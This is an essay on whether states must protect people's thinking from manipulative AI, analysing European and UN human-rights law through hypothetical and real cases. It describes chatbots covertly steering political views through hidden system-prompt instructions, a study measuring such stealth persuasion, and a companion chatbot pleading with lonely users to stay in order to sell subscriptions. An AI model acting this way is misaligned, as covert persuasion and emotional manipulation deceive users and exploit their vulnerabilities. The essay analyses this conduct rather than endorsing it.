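# Do states have a duty to protect people's thinking from manipulative AI?

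## What it would mean for a state to owe this protection

Human rights law began as a set of limits on governments. Over the past half-century, courts in Europe and elsewhere have held that a state may also have to act to stop private people and companies from violating rights that the state itself respects. Lawyers call this a positive obligation. Courts have recognised positive obligations in cases about domestic violence, polluting factories and abuse in private hospitals. They have not settled whether these obligations extend to companies whose AI systems manipulate users, and no court is known to have held a state responsible on that ground.

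### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that millions of people ask about recipes, homework and taxes. Without telling anyone, the company adds one line to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users never see. From then on, whenever a conversation turns to jobs or money, the assistant slips in an argument against universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every resident.

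In a crude case from May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant, let registered voters in three US states get used to it for four weeks, then ran it for eight more weeks with 3,160 of them. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's earlier view of basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, too little to tell from zero, although a finer three-question scale showed a slight shift. In another group, a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinion by 21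 points.

Some users sensed the steering, rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tries this risks losing customers. But the participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, and the instruction was deliberately mild, so a determined company might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

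A user who finds out about the hidden line has an obvious complaint against the company. Her complaint against the state is harder to explain, because no official wrote the line and perhaps none knew of it. Still, she can point out that she had no way of finding it and that only the state can force a company to disclose it. If her country has strict rules for political advertising on television but none for this kind of influence, she can point to that too. The government can reply that people meet one-sided influence all day, from newspapers, priests and relatives, and nobody expects the state to shield them from it. It can add that a government required to protect its citizens' thinking must also decide which influences are improper, and that governments have a bad record of making such decisions.

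### Duties to refrain and duties to act

If a ministry had ordered the company to add the line, lawyers would ask whether the state breached a negative obligation, its duty not to interfere with a right. If the company acted alone, they would ask whether the state had a positive obligation, a duty to act to protect a right, including against private parties. Akandji-Kombe (2007), in *Positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, illustrates the difference with a man who dies at a demonstration. If police officers beat him to death, the state has breached a negative obligation. If counter-demonstrators beat him to death while the police look on, the state has done nothing wrong unless it also has positive obligations.

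The judges who rejected that result sit on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the European Court). They apply the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Individuals can complain to the European Court once they have tried the remedies in their own country. States drafted the Convention in 1949 and 1950 with totalitarian governments in mind, and most of its articles are worded as limits on what states may do. Akandji-Kombe dates positive obligations to the Belgian linguistic case of 1968 and describes them as essentially the work of judges. States can therefore object that they never agreed to these obligations.

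Lawyers who defend the judges' step usually start with the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Airey v. Ireland* (1979). Johanna Airey wanted a judicial separation, which only the High Court could grant, from a husband who had been convicted of assaulting her. A lawyer would have cost £500 or more, she took home about £40 a week, and Ireland had no legal aid for civil cases. The Irish government argued that it had not stood in her way, since she was free to appear without a lawyer. The judges noted that the petitioner had a lawyer in all 255 separation cases between 1972 and 1978. They held that the Convention guarantees rights that are "practical and effective", and that where a right depends on action the state "cannot simply remain passive". They accepted that Ireland had not interfered with Mrs Airey, but found that its failure to act breached Article 8, which protects private and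 family life.

The judges split five to two on access to the courts and four to three on private and family life. Judge O'Donoghue objected that nothing barred Mrs Airey from going to the High Court.

Airey v. Ireland is also weaker support for a claim about chatbots than its fame suggests. Mrs Airey could not afford to use the state's own courts. She had also complained that Ireland failed to protect her from her husband, by not detaining him for treatment as an alcoholic and not making sure that he paid maintenance. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered applications, rejected those complaints before they reached the judges. The European Court applied states' duties to harm by private wrongdoers in other judgments, such as X and Y v. the Netherlands (1985). It found a breach in that case because a gap in Dutch criminal law left prosecutors unable to charge a man who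 had sexually abused a girl with a mental disability.

Horizontal effect is the effect of a constitutional or human right on relations between private parties. At the European Court of Human Rights, it works indirectly. As Akandji-Kombe explains, a private wrong puts a state in breach only if it can be traced to something the state failed to do or tolerated. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for officials, confirms that the Convention places no direct obligations on businesses that carry out no public function. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems*, a think-tank paper, makes a similar point about the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. So the user of the steered assistant would have to complain to the Court about her state's own omission, and the company would not be a party to the case.

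That omission can take different forms. A state can fail in its regulatory duty, which requires adequate laws, supervision and remedies for everyone. Here, that might mean a rule on hidden instructions and an authority able to enforce it. A state can also fail in its operational duty, which requires practical steps to protect identified people from a known, real and immediate risk, as when the police learn that a man means to kill his neighbour. A hidden political instruction affects millions of unnamed users, which points towards regulatory duties. If a regulator knows that a companion chatbot is urging a particular teenager towards self-harm, the operational duty also arises.

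### A power to protect and a duty to protect

A state can have the power to ban manipulative AI without owing anyone a ban. If it has only the power, parliament decides whether to use it, and the likely human rights complaint is that a ban went too far. A duty would also let a court hear the complaint that parliament did too little, and find the state in breach for failing to act.

On this protection, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, mostly gives states a power rather than a duty. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the treaty provides for the possibility of bans or moratoria on uses of AI that a state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which leaves much to the government's discretion. Similarly, EU lawmakers used their power to ban some manipulative AI systems in the AI Act, but the ban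 does not prove that human rights obliged them to.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024), a summary of the case-law on private life, lists factors that judges weigh when deciding whether a state has a duty to act, not just the power to do so. These include how important the interest is, whether essential aspects of private life are at stake, and whether the obligation that the applicant wants is narrow and precise or broad and indeterminate. A duty "to protect people's thinking" is extremely broad. A duty to make companies disclose standing political instructions is much narrower, so a careful lawyer would plead that instead. Some courts resist the idea that states have a duty to protect people at all, as the US Supreme Court did in DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989).

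Even where a duty exists, the European Court of Human Rights leaves states some choice in how to meet it, which it calls the margin of appreciation. The margin is narrower where a particularly important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake, and wider where European states disagree about how important the interest is or where the state has to balance competing rights. In Mrs Airey's case, the Court told Ireland that it could pay for lawyers or simplify the procedure, so long as she could effectively get to court. Control over one's own thinking sounds as intimate as anything in the Convention, which suggests a narrow margin for AI, but states generally have a wide margin in how they regulate business.

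### Cognitive autonomy, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The Convention has no article on cognitive autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs and make decisions through their own reasoning, without hidden or exploitative steering. A woman who asks a chatbot for the best arguments for and against basic income, checks a few of the figures and then makes up her mind has exercised cognitive autonomy, even if the chatbot influenced her a great deal.

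The Centre for Future Generations uses a related term, cognitive integrity, and accepts that nobody develops without outside influence. It considers influence compatible with self-determination if it meets two conditions. The person must in principle be able to notice the influence, weigh it against her own goals and contest it, and the influencing system must not exploit superior knowledge of her weak points to bypass her deliberation.

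Persuasion appeals to a person's judgment. A chatbot that says it will argue against basic income and then sets out the cost to taxpayers is persuading, however effective it is. Manipulation bypasses or exploits judgment. A company manipulates users when it programs its companion chatbot to answer a lonely user's goodbye with a plea not to leave, because such pleas keep people subscribed. Coercion leaves judgment intact but changes a person's options with a threat, as when someone uses an AI agent to warn a man that his private messages will go to his employer unless he pays.

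The hidden instruction about basic income fits none of these neatly. Each argument may be sound, and the user may weigh it with care, but she cannot weigh the instruction that selected it. The size of an effect does not settle how to classify it either. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved people far more than the covert steering did, yet it is much harder to call manipulative.

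### The questions a claim must answer

Anyone asking a court to hold a state responsible for the hidden line has to answer seven questions, and a legislator considering whether the state must act faces most of them too. The order matters because each answer shapes the next question.

1. Which right does the claim rest on? The Convention protects private life, freedom of thought, freedom of expression and free elections, and mentions manipulation nowhere. States may restrict private life for good reasons, whereas human rights law puts the forum internum, the inner sphere of thought and belief, beyond any restriction.

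2. What counts as the wrong? It could be the secrecy, the one-sidedness, the use of a person's weaknesses or the changed opinion. A claimant who picks the changed opinion has to prove that it changed.

3. How strong is the evidence? A shift of 1 point over eight weeks and a shift of 21 points in one conversation will turn up in opposing briefs.

4. Does that evidence trigger a duty? Judges look at what the authorities knew or ought to have known, how grave the harm is and what the state could reasonably have done. For less serious acts between private parties that harm psychological integrity, the European Court of Human Rights does not always insist on a criminal offence, and civil remedies may be enough. It has yet to rule directly on AI, and its nearest decision on elections, Bradshaw v United Kingdom, concerned foreign interference.

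5. How far does freedom of expression limit the duty? Users have a right to receive information, and a government that dictates what chatbots may write about basic income could violate one right in the course of protecting another.

6. What must AI developers, the companies that build AI models or offer them to the public, then do? The Convention does not bind them directly, so legislators have to turn the state's duty into rules that an engineer can follow. One candidate is outside audits, which Velez and colleagues think could work because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes.

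7. Who can sue? An applicant in Strasbourg generally has to show that the state's failure affected her personally, and has to go through the national courts first. Hidden influence makes the personal effect hard to show. The people whose views it moved may never learn of it, and in the experiment four in ten of those in the steered group never met the argument at all.

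## Choosing the right the claim rests on

The user who discovers the hidden instruction about basic income must base her complaint on an existing treaty right. Her choice affects who can hear the case, what she must prove and which justifications the government may offer. She could realistically rely on five rights, plus the right to free elections in Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention if she alleges that the steering distorted a vote.

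| Provision | Can a state restrict it? | Nearest cases | What a claimant gains | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of the Convention: freedom of thought | Not inside the forum internum | Pressure to abandon a religion; vegans in custody | The government cannot justify an interference | No ruling on covert influence |
| Article 10 of the Convention: freedom to hold opinions | Almost never, in theory | A teacher dismissed over her politics | Ordinary political opinions count | The text mentions only public authorities |
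| Article 8 of the Convention: private life | Yes, if lawful and proportionate | Sexual abuse, secret filming, mental health | Settled duties to act against private wrongdoers | Other interests can outweigh hers |
| Articles 18 and 19(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | No | A prisoner pressed to renounce communism | Covers thoughts on all matters | No binding judgment at the end |
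| Article 3 of the EU Charter: mental integrity | Yes, if lawful and proportionate | Consent in medicine and biotechnology | Names mental integrity outright | Applies only where EU law does |

### Freedom of thought in Article 9

Article 9 gives everyone "freedom of thought, conscience and religion", including the freedom to change one's religion or belief and to manifest it in worship, teaching, practice and observance. States may limit only the freedom to manifest a religion or belief. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) describes the right to hold or change a belief as "absolute and unconditional". A state may not dictate what people believe or use coercion to make them change their minds. If a claimant can show that AI manipulation falls within this absolute protection, the government cannot defend itself by arguing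 that regulation would be expensive or that the company has rights too.

The people who have won on this ground faced open pressure from state employees. In Ivanova v. Bulgaria (2007), a school dismissed its swimming pool manager because she would not leave an evangelical group. In Mockutė v. Lithuania (2018), psychiatrists at a public hospital tried to talk a patient out of her attachment to a meditation movement while unlawfully holding her there. Both cases concerned religion or spiritual practice. In *The Right to Freedom of Thought in the European Convention*, Benziger (2024) looked for a case centred on freedom of thought itself and found none.

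To qualify for protection under Article 9, a conviction must also reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted pacifism, veganism, opposition to abortion and attachment to secularism, but not Pastafarianism, a parody religion. A voter who vaguely likes the idea of basic income would not qualify. The hidden instruction influences an opinion she is still forming, and lawyers normally place opinions under Article 10.

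One old decision, Salonen v. Finland (1997), points the other way. Parents complained that officials would not register the name they had chosen for their child. The European Commission of Human Rights accepted that their wish was a "thought" under Article 9, because the concept is so comprehensive, but rejected the complaint, noting that nothing stopped the family from using the name. If a wish about a baby's name is a thought, a view about taxes presumably is too. But Benziger found no later decision that builds on Salonen.

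The European Court has also passed up better opportunities to develop the right to freedom of thought under Article 9. In Riera Blume v. Spain (1999), Catalan police handed members of an alleged sect to their relatives, who kept them in a hotel for ten days while specialists tried to "deprogramme" them. This may be the closest precedent for private people trying to change someone's beliefs without the state stopping them. The Court found the detention unlawful and saw no need to examine Article 9 separately. In Vavřička v. the Czech Republic (2021), it remarked on its own initiative that parents who objected to compulsory vaccination were really invoking freedom of thought and conscience, not religion, but found that they had not shown convictions serious enough for Article 9 to apply.

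The most helpful ruling for a claimant is the European Court of Human Rights' *G.K. and A.S. v. Switzerland* (2026). Two ethical vegans, one in a Geneva prison and the other in a psychiatric hospital, had asked for fully vegan meals and received informal letters that they could not appeal. The judges treated the complaint as a matter of thought and conscience, with no religion involved. They also confirmed that Article 9 can require a state to set up rules and enforcement bodies to protect individuals, the kind of duty a claim about AI would need.

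Verfassungsblog's *Recognition Without a Meal* (2026) warns against reading too much into the result. The judges required Switzerland to examine the requests properly but did not decide that it had to serve the meals. The vote was six to one, and the judgment was not yet final in August 2026. The two men had long-held ethical beliefs and depended on the state for their food, whereas the chatbot user has an unsettled opinion and can close the app. She would also face a 1996 Commission decision, which held that Article 9 does not, as such, guarantee preventive measures to protect freedom of religion. Benziger expects that decision to hinder anyone who wants states to act before technology does harm.

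### Opinions and private life

The freedom to hold opinions in Article 10 sets no threshold that a view must meet, so it covers the voter's half-formed view. *Protecting the Right to Freedom of Expression* (Bychawska-Siniarska, 2017), a handbook for lawyers, calls this protection "almost absolute" because the restrictions that Article 10 allows on speech do not apply to it. States must not indoctrinate their citizens, and even one-sided information from the state may be an unacceptable obstacle to forming a view. If a ministry had ordered the line about basic income, this freedom would be a natural starting point for the claim.

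Article 10 is harder to apply to a company than to a state because it protects opinions from interference "by public authority", and a government lawyer would cite those words. The European Court has read duties to protect into Article 10, but mostly for journalists and other speakers whom others tried to silence. The article also protects the freedom to impart and receive information, so the government can cite it against the claimant. Even the near-absolute protection for holding opinions looks doubtful in practice. In Vogt v. Germany (1995), a teacher dismissed over her work for the German Communist Party won her case, but only after the judges applied the ordinary test of whether the dismissal was proportionate.

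Article 8 protects "private and family life", home and correspondence, and lets states interfere when this is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. It does not mention the mind, but the judges have held that private life includes psychological integrity, and in Bensaid v. the United Kingdom (2001) they called mental stability an indispensable precondition for enjoying the right to private life. They have also repeatedly applied Article 8 to harm done by private individuals. In Söderman v. Sweden (2013), a man hid a camera in the bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter, and Sweden breached Article 8 because its law gave her no effective remedy. Her complaint resembles the chatbot user's because in both a private party acted in secret and the law had a gap.

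A claim under Article 8 can fail because the harm is not serious enough. Mr Bensaid, who had schizophrenia and faced removal to Algeria, lost partly because the judges were not persuaded that the move would affect him badly enough for Article 8 to apply. A teenager whom a companion chatbot has urged to hurt himself should meet that threshold, but a voter whose view of basic income has shifted by a point probably will not. Article 8 is therefore much better suited to protecting users from exploitation than from small shifts in their opinions.

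### The Covenant and the EU Charter

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, binds more than 170 states. Its Article 18 protects largely the same freedoms as Article 9 and expressly bans coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a belief. Its Article 19 treats opinion and expression in separate paragraphs. The first paragraph gives everyone the right "to hold opinions without interference", and does not add "by public authority". The restrictions in the third paragraph apply only to expression.

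In 1993 the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, stated that Article 18 covers thoughts on all matters and that states may not limit freedom of thought or the holding of opinions at all. The Covenant also forbids states to suspend Article 18 in an emergency. The Convention's list of rights that states may not suspend in an emergency omits Article 9, which Benziger thinks may have been an oversight by the drafters.

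The Committee has applied these articles to an attempt to change someone's politics. In Kang v. Republic of Korea (2003), a man had spent 13 years in solitary confinement under a system that offered prisoners better treatment if they renounced communism. The Committee found that the system violated his freedom of thought and opinion, read together with the ban on discrimination. Kang is more useful to the chatbot user than most Strasbourg cases because it did not involve religion, but the pressure was again open and came from the state. The Committee can also hear complaints only against states that have accepted the procedure, which the United Kingdom and the United States have not, and states that lose often treat its findings as advice.

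Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the only one of the five that names the interest at stake, a person's "physical and mental integrity". Its drafters had medicine and biology in mind, as its second paragraph covers informed consent, eugenics, trade in body parts and cloning. The EU's Court of Justice discussed the right in 2001 in a dispute over biotechnology patents. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, but they now do so whenever they apply the AI Act's ban on some manipulative systems. A claimant could ask a court to read that ban broadly in the light of Article 3. This is more promising than a claim based on Article 3 alone, for which there is hardly any case-law.

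### The argument for reviving freedom of thought

In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), Alegre argued that lawyers had neglected the right to freedom of thought because they assumed that nobody could reach another person's inner thoughts, and that online profiling had made this assumption unsafe. Alegre, a barrister, divides freedom of thought into rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated and not to be punished for them. All three cover trivial thoughts, such as which socks to wear, as well as grave ones. Governments must respect these rights themselves and pass laws that stop companies from violating them, and no proven interference can be justified.

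*Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI* (Rinaldi, 2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. Chatbots influence people through long, adaptive and personal conversations that look neutral, so political influence moves from public debate into private deliberation. Rinaldi criticizes courts for confining Article 9 to settled religious and philosophical beliefs, which leaves the conditions in which beliefs form largely unprotected. He would extend it to the integrity of the process by which people form beliefs and political judgments. The freedom to hold opinions in Article 10 would be a second safeguard, covering the stage between private deliberation and public expression. He intends this framework to constrain both manipulators and governments' responses to manipulation.

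The drafting history gives these arguments some support. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, who proposed the wording of Article 9, wanted to guard against police methods that "rob the suspected or accused person of control of his intellectual faculties". This concern about bypassing a person's judgment had nothing to do with religion. But the example is extreme, and the European Court now deals with forced confessions under the ban on torture and the right to a fair trial. *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* (Yildirim-Vranckaert, 2024) reviews the drafting records of all three major instruments. They show the French delegate René Cassin defending freedom of thought as the origin of all other rights, but describing its opposite as an obligation to profess a belief that one does not hold. The paper concludes that the records do not settle how the right applies to modern manipulation.

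The case-law offers less support. Alegre's right not to be manipulated rests on a scholar's chapter in a 2006 treatise on the Convention, and no judgment has adopted it. The main strength of Rinaldi's proposal is that it deals directly with the entry test. As Benziger also argues, a test of seriousness and cohesion makes little sense for a thought that someone is still forming. Article 9 supports the proposal too, since it expressly protects the freedom to change one's belief, and people change beliefs by thinking. But the European Court would have to drop or bypass a test that it repeated as recently as July 2026. The words "by public authority" would also be an obstacle to the second safeguard.

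### Why courts read an absolute right narrowly

Suppose a judge accepts that the hidden instruction about basic income interferes with the forum internum. Because nothing can justify such an interference, the judge cannot consider whether it was slight or whether a ban would be too burdensome. Other claimants might then object to a supermarket that pumps the smell of bread towards the door, or to a health ministry whose anti-smoking films work on viewers' fears. If these are also interferences, they are unlawful too. The judge can avoid that result only by holding that they are not interferences, and the safest way to do so is to define the term so narrowly that it covers little beyond coercion. That definition would also exclude the hidden instruction.

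In The Breaker's interview *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, Alegre says that anything presented as a replacement for human interaction crosses the line into manipulation. If the right to freedom of thought is absolute and covers such manipulation, every state would have to ban companion chatbots, even for adults who know exactly what they are talking to. Some people would welcome a ban, but very few judges would order one based only on the word "thought".

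A qualified right gives the judge more options. Under Article 8, a court can accept that secret steering affects private life and then weigh how serious it was, what the state had already done and how a rule would burden others. This makes the court more likely to accept that the right applies. But the government can argue that its consumer law was good enough, and it will often win because of the margin of appreciation.

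The choice may be less stark than the textbooks suggest. Roberts (2019), in *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, challenges the standard view that Article 9 neatly separates an inner sphere with absolute protection from an outer one with qualified protection. Yildirim-Vranckaert and Hyzen, in *Untouched minds in a tangled web*, also challenge it, arguing that lawyers have inherited from Descartes and Kant an idea of the mind as closed to outside influence. They see mental autonomy as something people develop through relationships and technology, and define it as control over one's thinking free from "illegitimate external influence". On that definition, a court could allow ordinary influence and still give absolute protection against the illegitimate kind. The scope of that protection would depend on the meaning of "illegitimate", which no treaty defines.

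A lawyer acting for the lonely teenager should therefore lead with Article 8. The voter has no good option, but pleading Articles 9 and 10 together is probably the least bad, with Article 8 added in case she can show distress. Pleading several articles has little downside, but the judges may rule on only one. They did not reach Article 9 in the Spanish deprogramming case or, as Verfassungsblog points out, Article 8 in the Swiss vegan case.

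### Proposals for new rights

Some scholars prefer creating new rights to extending existing ones. Their proposals, usually called "neurorights," would protect the brain and mental life with rights such as mental privacy and cognitive liberty, a person's control over their own mental processes. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes the worry behind these proposals, that devices that record or alter brain activity could expose or change mental life in ways existing law does not cover.

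Chile acted on that worry in 2021 by amending its constitution to require that the law governing the use of science and technology on people especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the US company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical signals. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence. He took Emotiv to court, and the company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data. An appeal court rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

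Girardi's victory shows that a national court can enforce mental integrity and privacy directly against a technology company, which the Strasbourg court cannot do. But he complained about who held his brain recordings, and nobody alleged that Emotiv had tried to change what he thought. A chatbot doesn't need brain signals, because users type out their fears and hopes for it. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score could have come from a headset or from software that analysed the applicant's old posts. Her position is the same either way, but a law limited to neural data protects her only if the score came from the headset.

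The latest international texts are broader in scope but create no new right. UNESCO's non-binding 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology calls on states to apply its principles consistently to neural and non-neural data that reveal mental states, and to consider treating both as sensitive. In an April 2025 resolution, the UN Human Rights Council asked its advisory committee for guidelines on applying the existing human rights framework to neurotechnology. Rules about inferring mental states would in any case not cover the simplest version of the hidden instruction, which gives every user the same arguments without inferring anything about them.

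Alegre sees no need for new rights because she thinks cognitive liberty is what freedom of thought means once lawyers work out its details. In The Breaker she adds that the larger gap is access to justice, since many people cannot afford to enforce the rights they already have. Yildirim-Vranckaert, by contrast, thinks the existing framework neither anticipates nor defines the new techniques. A new right could name manipulation, and so spare claimants the entry test in Article 9 and the "public authority" wording in Article 10. Its drafters would have to choose between an absolute right, which courts would probably read narrowly, and a qualified one, which would look much like Article 8. In Europe, a new right would also need a new protocol to the Convention, which would bind only the states that ratified it.

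## Telling manipulation from persuasion

Whichever right a claimant relies on, she must say what the company did wrong beyond influencing her. In February 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a declaration on manipulative algorithms. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts declaration on manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*, the ministers invited states to open public debates on the difference between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. They suggested that influence may be unacceptable when it is subliminal, exploits people's vulnerabilities or biases, or encroaches on the independence of their decisions. The declaration is not binding, and the ministers left others to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation.

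Consider a man of forty who lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot every evening. When he says he is going to bed, the chatbot replies that the nights are hard without him and begs him to stay a little longer. If he stays, it offers him a €15-a-month plan that would let it "remember" him better. He knows he is talking to software, but he doesn't know that the company chose this reply to goodbyes because it sells subscriptions. After six months he pays for the plan and often goes to bed an hour late.

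### Improper persuasion in Strasbourg

The European Court's closest cases concern religion and were brought by the people who did the persuading. Both came from Greece, where a 1938 law passed under the dictator Metaxas made proselytism a crime. The law defined the offence as an attempt to intrude on someone's religious beliefs in order to undermine them, whether by inducements, fraud or taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

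Minos Kokkinakis was a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness whom the police had arrested more than sixty times. In March 1986 he and his wife called on a neighbour in Crete, Mrs Kyriakaki. He told her he brought good news, talked about pacifism and read to her from Scripture for ten or fifteen minutes. Her husband, the cantor at an Orthodox church, told the police. The Greek courts convicted Mr Kokkinakis of exploiting her inexperience and low intellect, although she testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

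In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had breached Article 9. The Court held that religious freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, and that without this right the freedom to change religion would probably have no practical effect. It accepted that a state may punish "improper proselytism", such as offering material advantages to win members or putting improper pressure on people in distress, examples it took from a 1956 World Council of Churches report. But it declined to define the term in the abstract. Greece lost because its courts had repeated the words of the statute without specifying what was improper about the way Mr Kokkinakis had tried to convince his neighbour.

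A regulator that fined the chatbot company for "manipulating lonely people" would repeat the Greek courts' mistake of not specifying the means. It would have to name them, in this case a reply triggered by the user's goodbye, an appeal to guilt and a sales offer a few minutes later.

Mrs Kyriakaki also testified that she would not have let the couple in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses. The Greek government relied on the couple's false pretext. So did the dissenting judges who wrote that teaching a religion "entails openness and uprightness", in an opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria. The majority gave the pretext no visible weight, which suggests that concealment alone may not be enough to win a case in Strasbourg.

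### Rank and other kinds of power

Five years later the judges found some persuasion improper. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), three Pentecostal air force officers complained that Greek courts had convicted them of trying to convert junior airmen and some civilians. One airman testified that one officer had raised religion with him about thirty times and another about fifty. Both were polite. The judges found no evidence of threats or inducements but still held that Greece could punish the officers for approaching the airmen. They reasoned that a subordinate finds it hard to rebuff a superior or leave a conversation the superior has started, so an exchange of ideas that would be innocuous between civilians can become harassment or undue pressure in the military.

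The judges added that the officers need not have applied this pressure consciously. They also accepted the convictions involving a third airman, who had testified that he felt no pressure and had started the discussions himself, because they thought he must have felt constrained to some extent.

The judges reached the opposite conclusion about the same officers' approaches to civilians. Anastassia Zounara had sought the officers out to understand why her husband had joined their church. For about five months they urged her to join too, telling her that the devil possessed her and her children, and she developed psychological problems. The judges accepted that the breakdown of her marriage had distressed her, but they did not think that she needed special protection or that the officers had applied improper pressure, since she had eventually managed to cut all ties with the church.

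The man with the chatbot looks more like Mrs Zounara than like the airmen. He began the relationship, he is unhappy but not ill, and he can close the app. His lawyer could best answer that rank mattered to the judges because it made conversations hard to leave, and that the company designed the plea to have the same effect. A chatbot has no rank and cannot punish him, but it has months of his confidences, and the company can test hundreds of goodbyes on other users before choosing one for him. The analogy to the airmen would be stronger if the chatbot came with a real hierarchy, as when an employer or a prison provides a wellbeing assistant.

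The remark about unconscious pressure may be the most useful part of Larissis for AI cases. Engineers who train a chatbot to prolong conversations may never have intended it to plead with users to stay, but on this reasoning their lack of intent would not settle whether the pleading was manipulative. However, both Greek judgments concern what a state was allowed to punish, and the judges did not hold that Greece had to protect the airmen.

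### Four factors from the United Nations

*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the UN system to set out what the right to freedom of thought covers. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, starts from the fact that others influence our thoughts all the time, as when parents coax children to eat vegetables or governments nudge people towards organ donation. The Covenant's drafters did not want its ban on coercion to cover "moral or intellectual persuasion". Shaheed distinguishes manipulation, which engages and controls a person's psychological processes, from coercion and from direct alteration of the brain. He suggests that judges assess alleged manipulation case by case, considering four factors among others.

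- **Consent.** Did the person freely agree to the practice, knowing what it was? The man agreed to the terms of service and chooses to chat, but nobody told him about the reply to goodbyes.
- **Concealment.** Would a reasonable person be aware of the intended influence, for instance because the company labels an advertisement? He can see the plea, but nothing marks it as part of a sale.
- **Asymmetrical power.** Does the influencer use an imbalance of power to promote one narrative over others, and can the person readily change or appeal this? The company controls the conversation and offers no setting that turns the pleading off.
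- **Harm.** Some commentators treat harm as what separates manipulation from permissible influence, while others think it only makes manipulation worse. Shaheed adds that influence which undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even when it serves a good end.

A judge who worked through this list would probably find that the company had manipulated the man. But Shaheed offers no rule for cases where the factors conflict, and he expects their weight to change with the context. For example, he would give priority to power when digital filtering influences children, but might require harm before faulting a parent. This flexibility suits a judge looking back at one dispute, but it would give little help to a company that wanted to know before launch whether its goodbye message was lawful.

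Other criteria address whether an interference is serious enough for the absolute protection of freedom of thought, or whether the qualified protection of privacy is enough. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, takes these criteria from work by Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol. The criteria include the severity of the mental effects, the method, the person's vulnerability and how much control the person keeps over their thoughts afterwards. The man can think clearly about his chatbot the next morning, which suggests that the protection of privacy is enough. A child who relies on a chatbot for most of her company would have a stronger argument for absolute protection.

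### A threshold for serious cases

In *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Keese and Leiser (2025) propose that online manipulation interferes with freedom of thought when it affects a person's mental autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner". To decide whether it does, they first ask whether someone hid the influence or its source, and then whether the target was vulnerable or faced an imbalance of information or power. Third, the kind of thought affected must pass the European Court's entry test for convictions under Article 9, or the influence must target mental processes linked with core aspects of a person's external autonomy. Finally, they consider how often the influence occurred and how long it lasted.

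The company will answer the first question by pointing out that the plea appears on the screen in plain words. The man can reply that it hid its source, since the words seemed to come from a companion who missed him but came from a sales strategy. He can easily show an imbalance of information, but so could almost any chatbot user, which means this question excludes very few cases. He will probably fail on the kind of thought affected, because neither a wish to go to bed nor a choice between a free and a paid plan is a conviction. He would have to argue that control over his sleep, money and evenings is a core aspect of his external autonomy. Six months of nightly pleading would help him on frequency and duration only if that argument succeeded.

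Keese and Leiser keep the entry test, which Benziger and Rinaldi want the European Court to relax. Judges could therefore adopt Keese and Leiser's framework without abandoning precedent. The framework also inherits the test's weakness, although the alternative route through external autonomy reduces it.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. A host who sobs on the doorstep to stop a guest from leaving hides nothing. For Klenk, manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether it helps the other person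 see good reasons. His account fits the chatbot better, because the company picked the plea to sell subscriptions and would have picked recipe tips if those had sold more.

### Whether the manipulation has to work

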